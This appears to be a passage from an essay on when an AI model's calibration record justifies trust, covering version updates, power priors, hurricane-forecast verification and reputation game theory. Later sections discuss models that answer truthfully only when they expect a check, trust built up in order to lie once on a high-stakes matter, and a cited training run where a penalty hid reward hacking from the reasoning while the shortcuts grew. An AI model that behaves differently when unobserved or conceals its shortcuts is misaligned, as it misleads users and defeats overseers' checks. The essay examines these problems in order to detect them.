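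In October, Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000 in version 1.1. It removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some of the rest and wrote some new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Dropping easy questions can lower a model's accuracy and net score without changing its hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 2,400 of 6,000 questions right and 2,880 wrong, and declines 720. Its accuracy is 40%, its net score is −8 and its hallucination rate is 80%. If the testers remove 1,000 questions that it got right, its accuracy falls to 28% and its net score to about −30. Its hallucination rate is still 80%, because correct answers aren't part of the formula. The new and corrected questions could still change that rate.

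Hurricane forecasters have a similar problem, since each season brings different storms and some are harder to predict. The US National Hurricane Center deals with it by comparing every forecast with a simple fixed model. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the formula:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For storm tracks, the baseline is CLIPER5, a model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms but not the current state of the atmosphere. The skill is 70% if CLIPER5 misses by 200 miles and the official forecast by 60 in an easy season, and it is still 70% if those errors grow to 300 and 90 miles in a hard one. In 2025, official Atlantic forecasts made two days ahead had a skill of 72%.

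The baseline is an imperfect measure of difficulty. From 1990 to 2009, its errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in the errors of official one-day track forecasts, but only 23% for five-day forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues also warn that the baseline is less useful for judging forecasts of a single storm.

Testers of AI models could freeze an old model as a baseline and score it again whenever they change the questions or the grader. If its score drops by ten points, the test has become harder, at least for that model. Artificial Analysis already publishes the net scores of the same models on both versions of AA-Omniscience, which serves much the same purpose. One frozen model might not be enough, since a new grader could favor some models' style of answer over others'.

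### Keeping the old version

The surest way to keep a record valid is to keep using the version it was measured on. This is easy when the developer publishes the weights. Both builds of V4.1 Flash can be downloaded under separate names, so anyone with enough computing power can keep running the September build.

When people can reach a model only through a company, the company decides how long each version stays available. DeepSeek said in September that it would soon send all requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash, then kept V4 Pro available because customers wanted it. If fewer customers had wanted it, those who had tested V4 Pro carefully might have lost access to it.

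A frozen version also keeps making mistakes that its successors may have stopped making, and without web access it has no information about events after its training. A geologist might reasonably choose an untested new version over a well-tested old one if only the new one's training data covers last year's satellite measurements.

### Repeating the test

For most questions, evaluators can simply test the new version. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index on V4.1 Flash cost $477 when the index still included the original AA-Omniscience, whose 6,000 questions make a longer record than the seismologist could build up in a lifetime.

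Comparing both versions' answers to the same questions one by one can reveal changes that the averages hide. Suppose each version gets 900 out of 1,000 right, but the new one misses 60 questions the old one got right and gets right 60 that the old one missed. The averages are identical even though 120 results have changed. If most of the 60 new mistakes are about earthquakes, someone interested in the quiet fault should care much more about them than about the average.

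Reused questions are more likely to have leaked into the new version's training data. New questions avoid this, but they make the two versions harder to compare unless testers give them to both.

### Giving partial credit to the predecessor

Before anyone has tested the new version, the old version's record is still some evidence of how well calibrated the new one is. Suppose the old version made 1,000 claims at 97% confidence, and 970 were true. A listener who gave each claim a weight of 0.05 would count them as 48.5 true claims out of 50. She would still estimate that 97% of the new version's claims at that confidence are true, but she would be as uncertain as if she had seen only 50 results.

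She then adds the new version's own results at full weight:

estimate = (*w* × old correct + new correct) ÷ (*w* × old total + new total)

If 180 of the new version's first 200 claims at 97% confidence are true, the estimate is (48.5 + 180) ÷ (50 + 200), or 91.4%. Giving the old record full weight would give 95.8%, and ignoring it would give 90%. The old results matter less as results for the new version accumulate. Statisticians call this method a power prior and use it, for example, to include data from earlier clinical trials in the analysis of a new one.

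The hard part is choosing the weight. One way is to look at how much earlier updates changed the success rate at the same level of confidence. Let *p* be the old success rate, *n* the number of old claims, and *τ* the typical size (the standard deviation) of the change from one version to the next. Someone who predicts the new version's rate from the old record can be wrong for two reasons. The old record is a limited sample, which contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*, and the update may have changed the rate, which contributes *τ*². A sample of *m* results from the new version itself would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*. Setting the two totals equal shows how many new results the old record is worth:

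*m* = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ *n* + *τ*² ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)))

The weight is *m* ÷ *n*, where *m* is the number of new results the old record is worth and *n* is the number of old claims. With 1,000 old claims and a success rate of 97%, a weight of 0.05 is right if updates typically change the rate by about 2.35 percentage points. If they typically change it by ten points, the old record is worth about three new results, and the weight should be about 0.003. The formula is rough when the success rate is close to 100%, since the rate then has little room to rise.

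A larger record from the old version hardly helps. If updates typically change the rate by 2.35 percentage points, a million old claims provide only about as much evidence as 53 new ones, because knowing the old rate precisely doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much the update changed it. Each old claim would then count as about 0.00005 of a new one, so the same weight can't suit records of every size.

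The developer's description of an update isn't enough to decide how much weight to give the old record. DeepSeek's July update might have sounded minor, yet it changed the hallucination rate by 11 points. Accuracy did not change at all, so different parts of a record may need different weights. Early results can also show that the old record was given too much weight. If the new version is right on only 180 of 200 claims it made with 97% confidence, the update has probably changed more than the listener assumed.

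Developers would like to give the old version's record a high weight if it is good and a low weight if it is bad. Whoever chooses the weight should therefore set it, and say what would make them lower it, before seeing the new version's results.

### How hurricane forecasters and medical regulators handle new versions

The National Hurricane Center needs more than good results from a model's developers before it relies on the model. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the center and its partners verified and tested AI models before using them for any operational decisions. Forecasters began using them alongside other models in 2025, while learning where each did well or badly. The AI models predicted Hurricane Melissa's track and strength early, but Hogsett declines to judge a model by one success and says that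 fully evaluating a new one takes a long time.

The center also tries to compare models on the same storms. Google DeepMind's model wasn't available at the start of the 2025 season, so Cangialosi and colleagues left the first two storms out of their main Atlantic track comparison for every model. On the remaining storms, Google DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. Lowry reports that it did better again in 2026. Both analyses call the model GDMI, but readers can't tell from the name alone whether Google changed the weights between the two seasons.

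An update can affect one part of a model's record without affecting another. In August 2026, the developers of the European Centre's AI model introduced a correction for its tendency to underestimate the strength of storms. The correction adjusts the forecast after the model has run. If it doesn't change the predicted tracks, the model's good record on tracks still applies, and only its record on intensity has to start again.

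The developers tested the correction on storms from 2025, and it cut the intensity error to a third. This is encouraging, but they already knew that the model had badly underestimated those storms. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record. A correction that raises forecast intensity should look especially good in a season like that, and it might overshoot in a quieter one. Lowry writes that the model could compete with DeepMind's if the improvement carries over to future seasons.

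Even an improvement can mislead people who have learned to allow for a model's old faults. Hurricane forecasters use a tool called HCCA, which weights several models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. Suppose such a tool adds 20 knots to one model's wind speed forecasts, and the developers then fix the model. Until the tool's correction is updated, the adjusted forecasts will be 20 knots too high. A listener who has learned to read a language model's 90% as 80% will make the same kind of mistake if the next version is no longer overconfident.

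The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices seek approval for updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law at the end of 2022, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

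An AI developer could make a similar commitment about calibration, such as promising to replace a model only if the new version's claims at 90% confidence are right between 88 and 92% of the time on a private set of questions, with a separate result for each subject. People could then rely on the model's name to some extent, because every version released under it would have passed the same test. This would protect them only on the kinds of questions in the test, and the developer would need to know the answers before releasing the update.

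### Claims that take years to settle

Defenders of records can argue that updates are a small problem because a new model version can quickly build its own record. It can answer thousands of questions in hours for a few hundred dollars, whereas a scientist who lost her reputation might need twenty years to build another. This is a good reply for textbook facts, arithmetic and anything else with an answer key, where there is little excuse for relying on a predecessor's record.

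But a five-year forecast takes five years to check. If a developer releases a new version today, it can make 10,000 such forecasts by tomorrow, but the first results will arrive in 2031. If the developer replaced builds as often as DeepSeek did behind the name deepseek-chat, about 26 more would have run under the same name by then. The seismologist may have changed in five years too, but her next forecast will come from much the same mind.

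Testing the new version on old forecasts doesn't solve this. If a language model is trained in 2026, its training text probably covers the earthquakes of 2021 to 2025, so asking it to "forecast" them would largely test its memory. Developers could train a version without any text from those years, but that would be a different version from the one people use.

An old version's record is therefore only partial evidence about the new one, and it becomes weaker with every update. If each of 26 updates independently changes the success rate by about 2.35 percentage points, the variances add up, and even an enormous record of five-year forecasts would be worth only about two results from the current version. This rough figure may be too pessimistic, because updates might mostly improve a model's forecasts, in which case the old record would be a reasonable minimum for the new version. But GPT-5.6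 Sol's higher hallucination rate shows that later versions aren't better in every way, and nobody yet knows how much a typical update changes the accuracy of long-range forecasts.

Developers could keep every version's forecasts, labeled with the exact build, and score them when they come due. The National Hurricane Center does something similar over a few days. When a storm changes unexpectedly and the center issues a special advisory, it still scores its original forecast. After a decade or two, a developer's archive would show how much success at five-year forecasts varied from one version to the next, and so how much earlier versions' records should count toward trusting a new one. The first results for fifty-year forecasts, like the one about the quiet fault, would arrive in the late 2070s.

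## Whether a model answers the same way when no check will follow

Even if the version that makes the earthquake forecast is the one that earned the record, the argument still needs its fourth premise, that the model answers open questions the same way it answered test questions. The same kind of premise would fail for a dishonest jeweler who values rings accurately for customers who plan to get a second opinion and overcharges everyone else. Every valuation that anyone checks is right, but her perfect record doesn't help predict the price she will quote a trusting customer.

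### Competence and sincerity

The jeweler is competent but insincere. Competence is the ability to work out the right answer and how likely it is to be right, while sincerity is saying what you believe. Philosophers disagree about whether AI models have beliefs, so it is safer to define a model's sincerity by its behavior. A model is sincere if it gives the same answer with the same confidence whether or not a check is likely, even if that answer is wrong.

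A long record is strong evidence of competence. A source that is right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of getting 50 independent questions right in a row, while one right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance. Fifty correct answers are therefore about 117 times as likely from the better source. But the jeweler would pass this test too, because she has to know what a ring is worth to be accurate when a check will follow.

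### Why a thousand correct answers can change nothing

Suppose a source is either honest all the time or truthful only when it expects a check. Economists use similar types in their models. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), for example, a player is either an honest type who never lies or an opportunist for whom lying costs nothing. Suppose also that both types know the subject equally well and that the opportunist always recognizes a test. Both then answer every test question truthfully, so for any number *n* of correct answers

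P(*n* correct answers, if honest) ÷ P(*n* correct answers, if truthful only when checked) = 1

By Bayes' theorem, the listener multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. If she began 80% confident that the source was honest, or at odds of 4 to 1, she should still be 80% confident after a thousand or even a million correct answers.

This does not make suspicion reasonable. A listener who began at 99% should stay there. She may have good reasons for starting that high, such as knowing how the developer trained the model, but those reasons have to come from outside the record.

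The ratio is exactly 1 only if the opportunist never mistakes a test for an ordinary question. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making that mistake on each test question and answers falsely whenever it does. Its chance of getting 1,000 questions right is then about 0.004%. If the honest source is always right, it is about 23,000 times as likely as the opportunist to get a perfect score. If the opportunist's chance of making the mistake is only 0.1% per question, the ratio falls to 2.7, which would raise the listener's confidence that the source is honest from 80% to about 92%.

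A calibration record is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the source can't tell when someone will check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that models sometimes suspect they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

### Building trust and cashing it in

The jeweler sorts her customers by whether they will check. A more patient cheat might tell everyone the truth for years, then lie once when the stakes are high. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. In *Reputation Pays*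 (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987), an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend, and the partnership lasts until someone exploits the trust it has built.

Suppose an adviser could gain $1,000 by lying about any of nine small matters, or $1 million by lying about a tenth, larger matter, and the listener will never trust the adviser again after a lie. An enemy gains most by telling the truth about the small matters and lying about the large one. If enemies lied about half of all small matters and friends lied about none, nine truthful answers would be 512 times as probable from a friend as from an enemy. But if enemies always wait for the large matter, nine truthful answers are equally probable from either, so the listener learns nothing from them about whether the adviser is a friend.

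Some of this applies to an AI model. Outsiders don't know exactly what behavior its training produced, it loses nothing by writing a false answer, and a question often shows how much depends on the answer.

Other assumptions fit AI models badly. Sobel's enemy wants to mislead the listener, and there is no general reason to think that a model's aims are opposed to its users'. The enemy also remembers its earlier advice and benefits from being trusted later. A chatbot often starts each conversation with no memory of the others, and the developer may replace it within months, so it is less likely than a human swindler to spend years preparing for one big lie. But a model could produce the same pattern without a plan. If training had left it with a habit of answering accurately on small matters and misleadingly on large ones, its record on small matters would look just as good.

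*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a version of the advice game in which the listener always learns the truth before asking for more advice. Of the game's assumptions, this one fits uncheckable claims worst. In the last round, the adviser no longer has a reputation to protect. An uncheckable claim resembles that last round, except that the source can keep making such claims because nobody ever catches it making a false one.

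Morris works out what advice is worth in the last round. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer. A good adviser reports her honest opinion, which is right with probability *γ*, while a bad one always says yes. If the listener thinks the adviser is good with probability *λ*, then

P(yes is right, if the adviser says yes) = (*λγ* + 1 − *λ*) ÷ (2 − *λ*)

With *γ* at 90% and *λ* at 80%, the answer is right about 77% of the time. The adviser's record would still show 90%, because both types were truthful in the earlier rounds.

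A much smaller doubt about sincerity can matter more when the claim is surprising. In the earlier example of 59 surprising assertions, the model was about 180 times more likely to assert a hypothesis if it was true than if it was false, and 15% of its assertions were true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model would assert a particular hypothesis whatever the evidence. The ratio for that hypothesis falls from 180 to about 60, and the probability that it is true falls from 15% to less than 6%.

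Honest mistakes make insincerity harder to detect. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to sources whose private information is sometimes wrong. They found that an opportunist with such information can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because a lie can pass for a mistake. If the honest source and the earlier opportunist, which gives itself away on one test question in 100, are both right on only 90% of the questions they answer truthfully, a score of 900 out of 1,000 is only about 1.5 times as probable from the honest source. When truthful answers were always right, a perfect score was 23,000 times as probable from the honest source.

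A cautious listener might rely on a source for small matters first, then for larger ones as it proves reliable. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows when this is the best arrangement. In its model, the doubt is about the person receiving the advice, who may secretly want a different decision from the adviser. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes should start small and grow, and the larger the conflict, the smaller they should start and the faster they should grow. The person with hidden motives behaves well early on because most of what she could gain comes later.

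Trust can grow in stages because both sides see what happened after each round. Someone who trusts a model with a small calculation, then a large one, can find out each time whether it was right. But if she then trusts it with a fifty-year forecast, she will not find out in time to withdraw her trust.

### Behavior that improves only where graders look

A model can also fail the fourth premise without anything like an intention to deceive. Training uses rewards to change a model's behavior, and graders can reward only what they can see. If a fault shows up in two places and graders penalize it in only one, training may remove it only there.

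Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking extended to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

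Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. If shortcuts became 26% more common, the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

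The run shows that a penalty can remove the signs of a fault while the fault remains. The same could happen with calibration if a developer penalized overconfidence only on questions with an answer key. But the run was small and concerned shortcuts, so it can't show how often models misstate their confidence in factual claims.

A model that learns to state its confidence carefully on graded questions might also do so on ungraded ones, much as training on math improved a small model's programming in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Nobody can tell from the graded questions alone whether this has happened.

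### Can the developer's good name stand in for the scientist's?

A seismologist who contradicts her field risks her reputation, and her willingness to do so is some evidence that she means what she says. A model risks nothing by making the same claim, so its claim doesn't come with that evidence.

Wanting to protect a reputation can also make an honest person less informative. Morris mentions a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but worried that if she said so, officials would think her soft on communism and might discount her other advice. She therefore had a reason to recommend the opposite. Morris shows that when such concerns are strong enough, the listener learns nothing from the advice. A seismologist might withhold a sound but startling forecast for the same reason.

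With an AI model, only the developer has a reputation to lose. The developer is in some ways a better guarantor than an individual scientist, because it outlasts each model version and can test a model far more thoroughly than its customers can.

But the threat of losing customers is weak where detection is unlikely. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $1 million a year by letting its model sound more certain about open questions, and would lose $500 million if people found out. Financially, it would have a reason to hold back only if the yearly chance of discovery were above 0.2%. The chance is surely higher than that for textbook facts, where thousands of customers can notice mistakes, but it may not be for fifty-year forecasts. Concern for its reputation may therefore keep a developer careful about the same claims that a calibration record already covers.

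Commercial interest also makes a developer's assurances hard to interpret. Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that Google defended its new model a day after unveiling it with impressive scores, while some people were saying it struggled in real-world use. Google may well have been right. But a company has a reason to defend a new product whether or not the complaints are fair, so its defense alone is weak evidence, for much the same reason that the opportunist's correct answers are.

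Developers also decide when to publish their evidence. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published the report weeks after releasing the model, and that an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". Firms may also build a reputation for quality to exploit their customers later, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note in a study of how spies conceal what they know.

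Even an honest developer can vouch only for what it knows. If it has tested the model only on questions with known answers, it is no better placed than the listener to judge the model's answers to open ones. The developer's word is stronger evidence if the developer has tested how the model behaves when no check seems likely, and stronger still if outsiders ran the tests.

### Checking claims that seem uncheckable

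Defenders of calibration records can reasonably reply that testers can check some of the claims that the model had no reason to expect anyone to check. Suppose the model says, during ordinary work, that a quiet fault last ruptured about 3,000 years ago. Few users could test that, but geologists can dig a trench across the fault and date the disturbed layers of soil. Testers could collect many such claims from ordinary use after the model has made them, pick some at random, and pay for whatever work it takes to check them.

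Testers need to choose claims at random and include ones that are hard to check. If they chose claims by a predictable rule, a model could be truthful about only those claims. If they checked only claims that were easy to check, the sample would leave out the ones that seem safest to get wrong.

Suppose testers check 60 independent claims that the model made with near certainty, and all 60 are true. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of such claims are false. The result is also evidence that the model is sincere, because an opportunist that expected no check would probably have misled them at least once. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an opportunist would mislead. The table assumes that a sincere model would get all 60 right, and that the listener initially thought the model was 80% likely to be sincere.

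| Share of such claims on which an insincere model misleads | Its chance of passing 60 checks | Probability of sincerity after 60 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 650,000 | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 81% |

Sixty checks would expose a model that often misleads people, but they would do little to rule out the possibility that it rarely does. If all sixty found no error, the upper limit on its rate of false claims would be about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 checks without an error. At $50,000 per check, the total cost would rise from $3 million to $15 million.

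Claims made at 90% confidence are harder to use. A sincere, well-calibrated model should get about six of 60 such claims wrong, and one that also misled people on 5% of claims would get about nine wrong. Chance could easily produce that difference.

Random checks are also unlikely to catch Sobel's patient enemy. If a model misleads people only on the one claim in 10,000 with the highest stakes, 60 random checks have about a 0.6% chance of including that claim. Testers should therefore check high-stakes claims more often than random sampling would, although few of them may be checkable.

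A false claim in the sample would not by itself show that the model was insincere, because the question might have been too hard for it. To separate the two explanations, testers could give the model the same questions both in an obvious exam and during ordinary work. If it did much better on the exam, lack of ability could not fully explain its errors during ordinary work.

This comparison works even for questions whose answers nobody knows. If the model gives the quiet fault a 60% chance of rupturing when the question looks like a test and 90% when it doesn't, the fourth premise is false for that question. A gap of a few points would mean little, because Meyer and colleagues found that small changes in wording moved stated confidence by four to eight points on average. Matching figures would be only weak evidence for the premise, since the model might have taken both versions of the question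 for tests, or neither.

Developers could also use expensive checks in training to sometimes reward or penalize answers to questions that look uncheckable. That would address the problem in Google's example more directly than testing does, because it would extend the penalty to answers that graders had not been checking. Testers would then need claims of kinds that the training had not covered, to find out whether the improvement carried over to them.

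However many checks testers pay for, they can test a model only on claims that can be checked. A trench can reveal when the fault last ruptured, but not whether it will rupture in the next fifty years. A model that could tell these two kinds of claim apart might be truthful about the past and careless about the future, and 60 successful trenches would not rule that out. But they would make it less plausible if the dates and forecasts concerned the same faults and came up in the same conversations, because the model would then have to change its behavior from one sentence to the next.
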